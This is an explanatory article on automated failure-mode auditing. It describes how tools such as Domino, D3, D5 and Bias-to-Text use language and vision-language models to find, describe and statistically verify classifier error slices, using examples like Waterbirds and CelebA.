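# Automated failure-mode auditing with language models and vision-language models

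## What a failure description is and what makes one good

Automated failure-mode auditing uses one AI model to find where another goes wrong and to describe those failures in plain words. The auditing model is a language model or a vision-language model (a model that relates images to text), and the model it examines is called the audited model. The auditing model produces a failure description, which is a sentence stating the conditions under which the audited model errs or behaves in a way its developers did not intend, such as "misclassifies seabirds in woodland." An accuracy figure such as "97% accurate" is not a failure description, nor is a folder of misclassified photographs, because neither states those conditions.

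Developers want failure descriptions because a good average score can hide a serious failure. The example of a small bird classifier illustrates this problem and most of the field's vocabulary.

### A bird classifier and its backgrounds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs, sorted the species into waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards and the like) and landbirds (all the rest), and pasted each bird onto a new background. The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes; the land backgrounds are bamboo forest and broadleaf forest. In the training set 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, so a classifier can get most of the pictures right from the background alone. The background here is a spurious correlation: a feature that goes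 with the label in the training data but is not what the label means. (Systems that pursue goals have a related failure, goal misgeneralization, in which the system competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training.)

Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on these pictures in the ordinary way. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but only 60.0% on waterbirds on land, the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Accuracy on the group where a model does worst is called worst-group accuracy. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) reports 97.3% average and 62.6% worst-group accuracy for the same kind of classifier.

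Both numbers can be true because the group with low accuracy is tiny. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, about 1.2%, and Sagawa and colleagues weight each group in the test average by its share of the training set. An accuracy of 62.6% on that group therefore lowers the average by less than half a percentage point. A classifier that got every waterbird on land wrong could still score 98.8%. Training accuracy did not reveal the failure either, because the network classified all 56 of those images correctly and failed only on new ones.

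Waterbirds is artificial, but the same thing happens with ordinary photographs. One common task on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, is to tell blond hair from dark. The training set has 162,770 images, and 1,387 of them show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues measured 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group.

A group like "waterbirds on land" is an error slice: a coherent group of inputs on which a model does worse than it does overall. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, turn the second half of that definition into a formula. For a model $f$, a set of images $D$ and a group $\Phi$ within it,

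$$\text{Gap}(f,\Phi) = \text{accuracy of } f \text{ on } D \;-\; \text{accuracy of } f \text{ on } \Phi,$$

and the model underperforms on $\Phi$ if the gap exceeds a threshold, which they set at 20 percentage points. With the whole of Waterbirds as $D$, the gap for waterbirds on land is 97.3 − 62.6, or 34.7 points. Coherence is harder to put in a formula. It means that a person could recognise what the members have in common.

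### Why the answer should be in words

The first tools for images found the groups and left people to name them. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) searched a network's last hidden layer, where similar inputs have similar representations, for regions with many bad predictions, and returned the examples in them. In a set of face images, a person could see patterns such as side views, small children and faces in shadow. The researchers struggled to see patterns in Amazon reviews by reading them, and noticed that one group consisted of reviews in Spanish only after counting which words were unusually frequent. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) was the first slice-finding tool to describe its slices in language. It clusters errors in a space that holds both images and text, then retrieves the phrases nearest to each cluster. It produced the exact name of the slice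 in 35% of its test settings. Kim and colleagues object that this kind of retrieval can only return phrases from a list written beforehand. More recent tools use a captioning model or a language model to write the descriptions.

People often describe a model's failures incorrectly. Johnson and colleagues asked 15 computer science students to look at groups of 20 photographs and write down where an object detector was failing. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar tool called PlaneSpot, and some were random errors. The researchers then checked the descriptions on fresh samples of matching images. Of the 136 descriptions they could check, 51% were correct. The rate was 73% for Domino's groups, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for the random errors, and only Domino's lead over the random errors was statistically significant. Three students saw each group, and for 75% of the groups from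 the two tools, at least one student described something different from the others.

The study also found, more importantly for automation, that the number of the 20 images fitting a student's description had almost no bearing on whether the description was correct (a correlation of 0.08 with the size of the gap). Johnson and colleagues suspect that this is because of how the tools select images. A tool that looks for errors can return the few failing members of a group that the model mostly handles well. For example, it might return twenty misclassified gulls, all in front of bamboo. "Gulls in front of bamboo" would fit all twenty images, but it would be wrong as a description of the failure if the classifier got the next two hundred such gulls right. A language model that reads captions of the same twenty images has no more evidence than the student. A tool that describes failures in words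 therefore removes some labour and some disagreement, but somebody still has to test the descriptions on other images.

### How the tools work

Most of the tools go through four steps: they gather evidence, propose descriptions, verify them and report the survivors.

For the bird classifier, gathering evidence means running it on labelled images and separating the waterbirds it got right from those it got wrong. A captioning model can then describe each picture in a sentence, such as "a bird standing in a bamboo forest". The proposer reads these examples and writes candidate descriptions, which might be "bamboo", "forest" and "bird". The verifier tests each candidate on data, preferably on held-out data, which is kept from the proposer and used only for testing, to guard against the problem in the example of the twenty gulls.

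To test "bamboo" on thousands of images, the verifier needs a way to tell which of them show bamboo. Many tools use CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP turns an image or a text into a vector in one shared space. Training works on batches of $N$ true pairs: it raises the similarity of those $N$ pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ false pairings in the same batch. The similarity of a phrase $a$ and an image $x$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors,

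$$\text{sim}(a,x) = \frac{f_{\text{text}}(a)\cdot f_{\text{image}}(x)}{\lVert f_{\text{text}}(a)\rVert\,\lVert f_{\text{image}}(x)\rVert},$$

where $f_{\text{text}}$ and $f_{\text{image}}$ are CLIP's two encoders. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A picture of a gull among bamboo should score higher with "bamboo" than a picture of a gull at sea.

The verifier now has a score for every image and must check whether the score is associated with failure. A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve). Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, proves that this area equals the probability that a random member of one group scores above a random member of the other. A value of 0.5 means the score separates the groups no better than chance. Kim and colleagues scored waterbird images by their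 similarity to "bamboo" and got an AUC of 0.29 for correct classification. A correctly classified waterbird therefore outscored a misclassified one in only 29% of pairs, so the misclassified images were usually more similar to "bamboo". For "bird" the AUC was close to 0.5, as expected, because every image contains a bird.

In the reporting step, the developer gets a ranked list, usually with scores and sample images. Newer tools follow the same outline. *GH-ESD* (2025), which looks for failures in object detection, combines a language model's predictions of likely failures with descriptions of image regions. It then uses a vision-language model to link each hypothesis to places in the images, and finishes with a statistical check.

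The tools differ mainly in the evidence they use. Some use the errors a model has already made on an existing dataset, as in the walk-through above. If the dataset has no images of waterbirds at night, these tools can't find errors on them. Other tools take two sets of texts or images, such as a model's failures and successes or the outputs of two models. They propose differences between the sets, then check them much as a statistician tests a hypothesis. A third group makes new test inputs. *FailureAtlas* (2025) does this for image generators by composing prompts from combinations of objects and attributes, starting with simple ones, and recording which ones the generator fails to draw. On an older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, it explored 439,467 combinations and marked 247,430 of them as error slices. Tools that make their own inputs aren't limited to an existing dataset, but they can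 find more failures than a developer could read. When the inputs are synthetic images, a fault in the images can also be mistaken for a fault in the audited model.

### Precise, novel and verifiable

A failure description can be true and still be of no use. Three standards recur in the cases that follow.

A description is precise if it picks out the failing cases and no others. "The classifier fails on pictures of birds" is not precise, because it covers every success in Waterbirds as well as every failure. Real descriptions are precise only to a degree. "Waterbirds on land" is the standard answer for this dataset, yet the classifier gets 62.6% of those pictures right, so most of what the description matches is not a failure. It also misses most of the failures, since waterbirds on land account for only about a sixth of all errors when the groups are weighted as in the training set. Sameni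 shows that the AUC is unaffected by how common failures are, whereas the share of matching cases that are failures depends heavily on it. When errors are rare, a description can therefore have a respectable AUC and still match mostly images that the model classifies correctly.

A description is novel if the developers did not already expect the failure it describes. "Waterbirds on land" is not novel here, because Sagawa and colleagues deliberately built that failure into the dataset. Kim and colleagues point out that their tool's keyword "bamboo" is more detailed than the dataset's own label, "land", but bamboo forest was one of the two land backgrounds the dataset's builders chose, so the keyword would not have surprised anyone who had read how the dataset was made. Datasets with a known flaw are good for checking whether a tool finds that flaw, but they cannot show that a developer would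 learn anything new from it.

A description is verifiable if a test could show it to be false. "The classifier struggles when the scene is confusing" is not verifiable, because anyone can call a scene confusing after the classifier gets it wrong. Natural-language explanations are especially prone to false positives because people can find many plausible stories to fit any behaviour after the fact (*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, 2025). A testable version of the classifier claim would be "accuracy on waterbirds in front of trees is at least 20 points lower than on waterbirds in general". Johnson and colleagues tested the students' descriptions in this form. They ranked images by CLIP similarity to the description, selected up to 40 true matches by hand, and compared the detector's accuracy on those with its accuracy on 100 typical images of the same object. They dropped 44 of the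 180 descriptions because they could not find 15 matching images. This risk is greatest for narrow descriptions, so making a description more precise can leave too few images to test it.

### Predicting errors and naming their cause

A description can meet all of these criteria and still be wrong about why the model fails. "Waterbirds on land" predicts errors, but the accuracy figures don't establish that the land causes them. Eyuboglu and colleagues list three common reasons for an error slice: the group is rare in training, the label is correlated with something else, or the group's labels are often wrong. Waterbirds on land are rare, and they also go against the correlation between waterbirds and water backgrounds in the training data. More pictures of them would help with either problem, but with other datasets a developer may need to know the cause to choose a remedy.

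*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that the usual explanation for misclassified birds, a misleading background, is incomplete. It studies concept bottleneck models, classifiers that first predict concepts a person can understand ("medium size", "lake") and then predict the label from those concepts alone. The models classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so a water background was not enough to cause an error. In one slice of landbirds misclassified as waterbirds, the model had also wrongly predicted "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds, as is every medium-sized bird on a lake, and the combination of size and background led to the wrong label. The background can still contribute to an error, but "fails on landbirds over water" would give a developer only part of the problem. Konforti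 and colleagues argue more broadly that an outside language model's explanation has no connection to the audited model's own computation and may miss the real source of an error. Their own method works only for models with this special structure and needs a good set of concept labels.

For other models, the usual test of cause is to change one thing and see whether the prediction changes. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023) does this by altering one attribute at a time in generated images. An age classifier, for example, became more likely to call a face older when the hair was shorter. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) edits a misclassified photograph until the classifier gets it right, and the edit suggests what was missing or misleading. The researchers then found 50 new photographs on the internet for each suspected error, and the classifier failed on 88% of them for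 bald eagles, 74% for wooden spoons and 48% for sandals. These high rates confirm a prediction about which photographs fail, but the evidence about cause still comes from the edit.

An edit meant to change one feature of an image usually changes others too. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), an edit meant to make a face male left the hair length unchanged but removed the makeup, because makeup and sex are correlated in the training data. If the classifier's answer changes after such an edit, either sex or makeup could be responsible. Waterbirds avoids this problem, unlike datasets of ordinary photographs, because its birds are cut-outs and a researcher can paste the same gull onto a lake and into a forest.

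## Describing how two collections of text differ: D3 and D5

The propose-then-verify method comes from research on comparing collections of text, where the goal is to find a sentence that is true of one collection's texts more often than the other's. If one collection holds the texts that a classifier gets wrong and the other holds the texts it gets right, that sentence is a candidate failure description. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, with a system usually called D3, for "describing distributional differences". A year later, a second system, D5, added a stated goal and statistical tests.

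### D3: propose from a few texts, verify on many

D3's proposer, GPT-3, could process only about 1,500 words at a time, so a prompt had room for five texts from each collection. A pattern in ten texts may be due to chance, so a second model checks every proposal on a larger sample.

The choice of those ten texts matters because the two collections usually overlap. If one collection is more often about the military, five texts drawn from it at random might not include a military one. D3 therefore trains a separate classifier to tell which collection a text came from, and favours the texts it classifies most confidently. It draws ten random sets of examples from the top 5% of texts, ten from the top 20% and ten from all of them. For each set, GPT-3 twice completes a sentence that begins "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1", which gives 3 × 10 × 2 = 60 hypotheses.

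The verifier is UnifiedQA, a question-answering model. It reads one text from each collection and answers a question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" D3 then swaps the two texts and asks again. If $V(s,x_1,x_0)$ is 1 when the verifier answers that text $x_1$ fits description $s$ better than text $x_0$ does, and 0 otherwise, the score for the pair is

$$\hat h_s(x_1,x_0)=\tfrac12\big(V(s,x_1,x_0)-V(s,x_0,x_1)+1\big).$$

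A verifier that always answers "yes" gives every description a score of 0.5, the same as guessing, so a bias toward "yes" cannot raise a description's rank. D3 averages the score over 400 random pairs and returns the five highest-scoring descriptions.

Neither model had been trained for these tasks. Zhong and colleagues collected 302 descriptions, such as "loves school", had GPT-3 write texts to fit each one, and paid crowdworkers to remove the texts that didn't fit. They then fine-tuned both models on the resulting data.

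The researchers tested D3 on 54 text classification datasets for which people had already described the positive class in words. They compared D3's descriptions with the human ones, without knowing which version of the system had written them. They counted a match if the best of D3's five descriptions meant the same as a human description, or nearly the same.

| Version of D3 | Matches out of 54 | Share |
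|---|---|---|
| Smaller GPT-3, no fine-tuning, no verifier | 4 | 7% |
| Smaller GPT-3, no fine-tuning, with verifier | 17 | 31% |
| Smaller GPT-3, fine-tuned, with verifier | 33 | 61% |
| Largest GPT-3, fine-tuned, with verifier | 41 | 76% |

Adding the verifier quadrupled the number of matches without any change to the proposer. The 76% figure is generous, though, because it allows five attempts and accepts approximate matches. The top-ranked description alone matched in 59% of the tasks, and it had mostly the same meaning as a human description in only 24%.

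The human descriptions were not always right either. Researchers had used one dataset, SUBJ, to test whether a model can tell subjective from objective writing. D3 described its two classes as quotes from film reviews and plot summaries of films, and Zhong and colleagues confirmed this in the paper that introduced SUBJ. In the benchmark, D3's descriptions had received the lowest rating, "unrelated", because they differed from the human ones.

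D3 also found a flaw that a classifier had learned. On a popular dataset of spam text messages, D3 reported that spam contains more hyperlinks. The researchers then gave ten of their own work messages, all containing links, to a classifier with 99% accuracy on that dataset. It marked all ten as spam, but none after the researchers removed the links. Because only the links changed, this is good evidence that they caused the misclassification. D3's proposer contributed most to this finding, since its verifier was worse at spotting hyperlinks than a simple rule would be.

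### D5: a stated goal and a statistical test

D3 returns its five best descriptions even if none of them is true, and it cannot determine which kind of difference the user cares about. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses both problems with D5. The user supplies two corpora, A and B, and a goal in ordinary language, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs from patients' reports. Each corpus is split in half, into an exploration split that D5 has access to and a validation split that only human raters see.

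D5 picks representative texts much as D3 does. It prompts GPT-3 with the goal and up to 25 texts from each corpus, and repeats this with other texts until GPT-3 has proposed 60 hypotheses. The verifier is Flan-T5, a language model fine-tuned on 3,138 crowdworker ratings to imitate a human rater. It reads one text at a time and judges whether the hypothesis is true of that text. D5 then runs a t-test, which estimates how easily chance alone could produce the difference between the two corpora, and discards every hypothesis with a p-value above 0.001. Finally, it repeats the process with the corpora swapped.

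The quantity under test is called validity. For a hypothesis $h$ and a text $x$, let $T(h,x)$ be the certainty, from 0 to 1, that $h$ is true of $x$. Then

$$V(h)=\text{average of } T(h,x) \text{ over corpus A} \;-\; \text{average of } T(h,x) \text{ over corpus B}.$$

If "mentions feelings of paranoia" is true of 30% of the reports on drug A and 10% of those on drug B, its validity is 0.2. For the final check, three crowdworkers rate each text on a scale from "certainly yes" (1) to "certainly no" (0), and $T$ is the average of their ratings. The automatic version of validity, $V'$, instead uses Flan-T5's judgements on the exploration split.

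SynD5, one of two benchmarks built by Zhong and colleagues, has 300 artificial problems, each with a difference that fits the goal and a more conspicuous one that does not. For example, if the goal is to compare topics, corpus A might be mostly about sport and all in English, and corpus B mostly about art and all in French. With GPT-4 as proposer, D5 gave the right answer in 27% of problems. That fell to 15% without the goal, 8% without the verifier and 5% without either. An answer counted as right only if an LLM judge found it equivalent to the reference. If similar answers also count, the full system scores 53%.

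The other benchmark, OpenD5, has 675 real pairs of corpora without known answers, including lyrics by two rappers, airline reviews from first class and economy, and inputs on which one model is right and another wrong. Three of the researchers rated 400 hypotheses for 100 of these problems, without knowing whether the proposer's prompt had included the goal. They scored relevance from 0 to 2, based on how directly a hypothesis bears on the goal. If the goal is to compare the writing style of good and bad essays, "write in first person" earns a 2 and "argue for abortion" a 0. 79% of hypotheses earned a 2 when the prompt included the goal, compared with 52% when it didn't.

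Raters judged novelty by asking whether somebody who knew the goal but had not seen the texts could have thought of the hypothesis in five minutes. In a comparison of bad and good airline reviews, "contain more negative language" scores 0, "complain about the crew members" scores 1, and "mention a language barrier with the crew members" scores 2. Hypotheses generated with the goal averaged 1.24, and those generated without it averaged 0.97. Raters agreed less on novelty than on relevance (a kappa of 0.37 against 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They also assumed that every hypothesis was true, so a false one could score 2 if it was specific and surprising, which makes novelty ratings of little use without a validity test.

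### How many discoveries are due to chance

A system that tests many hypotheses will find some false ones that look true. Suppose all 60 hypotheses are false. At the usual p-value threshold of 0.05, each has a 5% chance of passing, so about three will pass on average. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 95%. At D5's threshold of 0.001, the average falls to 0.06, or about one false discovery in every 17 runs.

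So strict a threshold also throws out true differences when there are few texts to test them on, as is the case when people do the rating. An alternative is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false discoveries among everything the researcher reports. The standard way to do this is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

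$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

and keeps the first $k$ hypotheses. Here $q$ is the share of false discoveries that the researcher will tolerate. With 21 hypotheses and $q$ = 10%, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.005 to pass on its own, but the twelfth can be as high as 0.057.

Human raters checked only 21 of the 3,296 discoveries that D5 produced on OpenD5, at a cost of about $1,500. Zhong and colleagues report that 13 of the 21 passed with a false discovery rate of 10%. The published p-values support only 12, since the thirteenth is 0.070 and would have to be 0.062 or less. More importantly, the researchers chose the 21 partly because they seemed likely to pass, so the results are weak evidence of how many of the other discoveries are true.

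The check also showed that the automatic scores were biased upward. Flan-T5's validity score was higher than the human one for all 13 discoveries, with an average of 0.29 compared with 0.12. The two scores were correlated (0.71), so the automatic score is useful for ranking hypotheses, but it overstated the size of the differences by a factor of about two and a half. A stricter p-value threshold would not fix this, because a verifier that misapplies a description in the same way thousands of times will produce a very small p-value.

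### Why the test needs new texts

The calculation above assumes that the hypotheses were fixed before the test, which isn't true if the proposer has read the test data. Imagine a classifier whose errors are random, and a proposer that reads 25 errors and 25 correct cases. Among the hundreds of properties a text can have, one will probably appear by chance in, say, ten of the errors and two of the correct cases. The proposer is likely to pick that property, because its task is to find differences. On the same 50 texts, the property has a validity of 0.32 and a p-value below 0.01, but its expected validity on new texts is zero.

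*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this error circular analysis, or "double dipping". *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* points out that using data twice does not always invalidate a test. A test becomes invalid when the way the researcher selected the hypothesis affects the result, as in the example.

D5 takes the proposer's examples from the exploration split and runs its verifier's t-test, with a threshold of 0.001, on the same split. It reserves the validation split for human raters. This overlap does little harm with large corpora. An average OpenD5 corpus has about 17,000 texts, so ten prompts of 25 texts would show the proposer about 3% of the exploration split. The overlap matters more when the texts are a good classifier's errors, because there are few of them. If the classifier has made only 400 errors, the exploration split holds 200, and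 ten prompts could show the proposer every one. The automatic p-value would then be close to worthless, and the developer would have to rely on the validation split.

### A worked example with a classifier's errors

For example, a classifier might label 20,000 product reviews as positive or negative and get 2,000 wrong. Corpus A is the 2,000 misclassified reviews, and corpus B is the 18,000 correctly classified ones. The goal is to understand which reviews the classifier gets wrong. D5 receives half of each corpus.

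One of the 60 hypotheses is "compares the product with an earlier model". Flan-T5 labels it true for 34% of the errors and 14% of the correct cases in the exploration split, which gives a $V'$ of 0.20 and a p-value far below 0.001. Crowdworkers then rate 100 errors and 100 correct cases from the validation split. Their ratings average 0.26 for the errors and 0.14 for the correct cases, so the validity is 0.12, with a p-value of about 0.02. If this was the only hypothesis the developer sent to the crowdworkers, it is statistically significant at the usual threshold.

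The description is still imprecise. If the crowdworkers' averages hold for all 20,000 reviews, it fits 520 errors and 2,520 correctly classified reviews. The classifier therefore misclassifies 17% of the reviews that mention an earlier model, against 9% of the rest. The description also misses about three quarters of the errors. Validity does not show how imprecise the description is because, like the AUC, it does not depend on how common errors are.

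A difference between errors and correct cases can also come from something the developer already knows. If the classifier does worse on negative reviews, "complains about the product" will have high validity but add no information beyond which class is harder. Comparing errors with correct cases that have the same true label avoids this problem. Zhong and colleagues did this when they used D5 on two models that judged whether a statement supports or undermines a claim. They looked only at statements that undermine the claim. Statements that only the GPT-3 model got wrong used positive or uplifting language more often than statements that only the other model got wrong, with a human-rated validity of 0.12. They suggest that the GPT-3 model may have taken "undermining" to mean "negative in tone". This is plausible, but D5 tests only whether the language correlates with the errors.

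*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) turned this kind of comparison within subgroups into a general method. In one test, the method had to recover known differences within relevant subgroups that were rare. It scored 0.53 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, while the same system without the adjustment scored 0.23.

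Xu and colleagues built on a tool that also removes D3's original limitation, which was that the prompt held only a handful of texts. The tool, introduced by Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, first converts every text into a list of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. It then selects the features that best predict the difference, and only then uses a language model to describe them. On three real datasets, 45 of its 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for the other methods tested. Other researchers have kept the language-model proposer but applied it to different material. VisDiff compares sets of images, and *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares the outputs of two language models, using held-out texts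 and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

### An independent use: language models and the brain

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used D5's method in *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* to describe a failure that is hard to see by reading. They had magnetoencephalography recordings, which measure the brain's magnetic fields, from people reading two chapters of a Harry Potter novel. They predicted the brain's response to each word from the internal representations of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model. They then ranked the sentences by prediction error and compared the 100 worst-predicted with the 100 best-predicted. They ran the verifier on sentences held out from the proposer, which D5 did not do.

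The top hypothesis was that the badly predicted sentences "have a high level of emotional intensity", with a validity of 0.25 and a p-value of 0.010. Several others concerned emotion, conflict or body language. The researchers used their own judgement to group the findings into two themes, social and emotional intelligence and physical commonsense. Neither theme included the joint-highest hypothesis, on complex sentence structure. Physical commonsense had weak support at this stage, because the hypothesis that fits it best, about characters interacting with their environment, had a p-value of 0.059. None of the top ten hypotheses would have passed D5's threshold of 0.001.

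Ten people then checked the hypotheses in 1,400 trials. In each trial, a participant saw one of the ten highest-ranked or ten lowest-ranked hypotheses and two sentences, one from the badly predicted set and one from the well predicted set. The participant chose the sentence that better fit the hypothesis, or answered that the hypothesis was equally true of both.

| Hypotheses | Badly predicted sentence fits better | Equally true | Well predicted sentence fits better |
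|---|---|---|---|
| Ten highest-ranked | 377 (53%) | 122 (17%) | 209 (30%) |
| Ten lowest-ranked | 336 (49%) | 159 (23%) | 196 (28%) |

The two rows differ significantly (p = 0.024), but not by much. Most of the difference is in the "equally true" answers, and participants did not choose the badly predicted sentence significantly more often for the highest-ranked hypotheses (p = 0.093). One participant completed 500 of the 1,400 trials. The answers therefore confirmed that the hypotheses tend to fit the badly predicted sentences, but only weakly supported the verifier's ranking.

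A further experiment gives better evidence for the two themes. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on questions about social situations and, separately, on questions about everyday physical tasks. Each version predicted brain responses better than the original during the period when the brain processes a word's meaning. At some points in that period, the social version improved more on social and emotional words than on other words, and the physical version improved more on words for people and objects. So the descriptions led to a change that reduced the failure. They applied only partly to Llama-2, a newer language model, for which the top hypotheses were mostly about physical actions, objects and events, and few were social or emotional.

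## Captioning the images a classifier gets wrong: Bias-to-Text

D3 and D5 compare texts, so they cannot examine an image classifier's errors directly. Bias-to-Text, which Kim and colleagues first posted in 2023, avoids this limitation by captioning the images. It produced the keyword "bamboo" for Waterbirds. For each class, it outputs a ranked list of words and short phrases, which a person has to turn into a statement such as "misclassifies waterbirds in front of bamboo."

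### From captions to scored keywords

The audited classifier labels a set of validation images. ClipCap, a captioning model, then writes a sentence about each image the classifier got wrong, and the YAKE algorithm extracts up to 20 keywords per class from those sentences. Unlike D5's proposer, YAKE does not compare the errors with correct cases, so it also returns words like "bird" and "species" that fit almost every picture.

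The verifier has to filter these out. It uses the CLIP similarity $\text{sim}(a,x)$ between a keyword $a$ and an image $x$, and subtracts the average for the correctly classified images of a class from the average for the misclassified ones:

$$s(a)=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{wrong}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{wrong}}}\text{sim}(a,x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{correct}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{correct}}}\text{sim}(a,x).$$

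The published scores seem to be multiplied by 100, since the difference between two cosines cannot exceed 2 and some scores are as high as 7. For waterbirds, "bamboo" scores 2.85 and "bird" scores −0.09. When Kim and colleagues need a cut-off, they keep keywords that score above 1.

A high-scoring keyword describes the exceptions to what the classifier has learned. On CelebA, for example, "man" scores highly for the class "blond" because the classifier associates blond hair with women.

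The method takes little compute. Captioning 19,867 CelebA images took about half an hour on one graphics card, and scoring the keywords took 33 seconds. But Bias-to-Text proposes and scores its keywords on the same images and has no significance test, so a keyword can get a high score by chance when a class has only a few errors.

### Does a high score mean a worse failure?

To validate the score, Kim and colleagues compared it with the AUC for correct classification, which was 0.29 for "bamboo". Across the waterbird keywords, the correlation between the two was −0.95. They conclude that a higher score indicates a stronger bias.

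This correlation is weaker support than it looks, because CLIP supplies both sides of the comparison. The score compares the average similarities of the wrong and correct images, and the AUC compares the same similarities in pairs. If the similarities in both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the score determines the AUC:

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{s}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right),$$

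where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma$ at about 3.6, a score of 2.85 gives an AUC of 0.29, and a score of 0 gives 0.5. As long as the spread is similar for all keywords, a correlation close to −1 is almost guaranteed, whatever CLIP is responding to. If CLIP gave high similarities to any green background, the correlation would be just as strong, but "fails on waterbirds in front of bamboo" would be wrong.

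An appendix to the paper allows a more independent check, because it also lists a plain accuracy for each keyword. These accuracies appear to come from the captions, since "species" and "biological species", which would occur in the same captions, both have 74.2%. Across the 20 waterbird keywords, the correlation between score and accuracy is about −0.06. Two keywords with 0% accuracy, "area" and "great bird", distort this figure and probably occur in very few captions. Without them, the correlation is about −0.40. For the 20 landbird keywords, it is about −0.57. So the score tends to be higher where accuracy is lower, but the correlation is much weaker than −0.95.

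Kim and colleagues also had CLIP sort images into groups, using prompts based on the keywords, and compared the groups with human labels. The groups were close to the labels for men in CelebA and for land backgrounds in Waterbirds. This is good evidence that CLIP recognises men and forests, but it doesn't extend to "bamboo", because the human labels only distinguish land from water.

A keyword's score does not measure how often the classifier errs, even when CLIP recognises the feature correctly. Kim and colleagues compared the standard Waterbirds classifier with one trained to do well on its worst group, which raises worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 89.9%. "Bamboo" disappeared from the waterbird keywords, but the score for "forest" fell only from 2.27 to 1.97. A classifier that makes very few errors can still have a high-scoring keyword if the misclassified images look alike.

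### Known failures and new ones

Many of the reported successes are on datasets with a known flaw. Bias-to-Text found the keywords "man" for blond hair, "forest" for waterbirds, and "ocean" and "beach" for landbirds. On a collection of artistic versions of ImageNet objects, it found "hand drawn illustration". The classifier's accuracy was 19.4% on images with that keyword, compared with 52.8% on the whole test set.

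The search for new failures used two larger datasets. Dollar Street contains photographs of household objects from families with different incomes around the world. ImageNet is a standard collection of 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes.

| Class | Keyword | Score | Accuracy for keyword | Accuracy for whole class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond (CelebA) | man | 1.22 | 38.2% | 86.0% |
| Wardrobe (Dollar Street) | cave | 1.83 | 0.0% | 60.7% |
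| Ant (ImageNet) | flower | 1.03 | 20.9% | 30.0% |
| Horizontal bar (ImageNet) | playground | 5.09 | 9.5% | 70.8% |
| Stethoscope (ImageNet) | baby | 1.23 | 24.4% | 69.1% |

The "cave" result came from photographs like one of a wardrobe in a Tanzanian home with an income of $32 a month. The classifier labeled it a poncho, and ClipCap captioned it "the cave is full of surprises", though the photograph showed no cave. Kim and colleagues looked at the images and concluded that wardrobes in poorer homes are often in dark places that resemble caves. The keyword was useful only because a person interpreted it, since the literal description "misclassifies wardrobes in caves" would be false. Earlier research had already shown that classifiers do worse on objects from low-income countries, so Bias-to-Text added a clue about what those objects look like.

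The ImageNet findings were less predictable. The classifier often mistook ants on flowers for bees, horizontal bars in playgrounds for swings, and stethoscopes near babies for pacifiers. Kim and colleagues feature the ant example most prominently, but it has the smallest gap in the table. The classifier got only 30% of all ants right, and its accuracy was about nine points lower when the picture included a flower. That gap is below Johnson and colleagues' 20-point threshold for underperformance. "Playground" is a much stronger finding, with a gap of 61 points.

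### Model failures and label errors

Bias-to-Text counts an image as misclassified whenever the prediction differs from the label, but sometimes the label is wrong. In ImageNet, the keyword "bee" came up for images that were labelled "fly" but showed bees, as the classifier had predicted. Kim and colleagues found the same problem with wild boars labelled as pigs.

Other images had more than one reasonable label. The keyword "desk" came from photographs labelled "computer mouse" that the classifier had called "desktop computer", and both objects were on the desk. "Market" came from images labelled "custard apple" that the classifier had called "grocery store".

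A developer can't tell from the keyword alone which of these problems has occurred. "Bee" is also a high-scoring keyword for the class "ant" (0.99), which could mean that bees are in the pictures, that the labels are wrong, or that the captioning model confuses ants with bees just as the classifier does. Mislabelled images need new labels, while a confused classifier may need more pictures of ants, so someone has to look at the images to decide.

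### Which keywords survive a change of model

To test how much the results depend on ClipCap, Kim and colleagues repeated the search with four other captioning models: BLIP, BLIP-2, CoCa and LLaVA. All five models produced the keywords "man" for blond hair, "forest" and "bamboo" for waterbirds, and "beach" for landbirds. The other keywords varied by model. All except ClipCap produced "boat", and BLIP, BLIP-2 and CoCa produced "ocean". Only ClipCap and BLIP-2 produced "woods", and only ClipCap produced "rainforest" and "lake".

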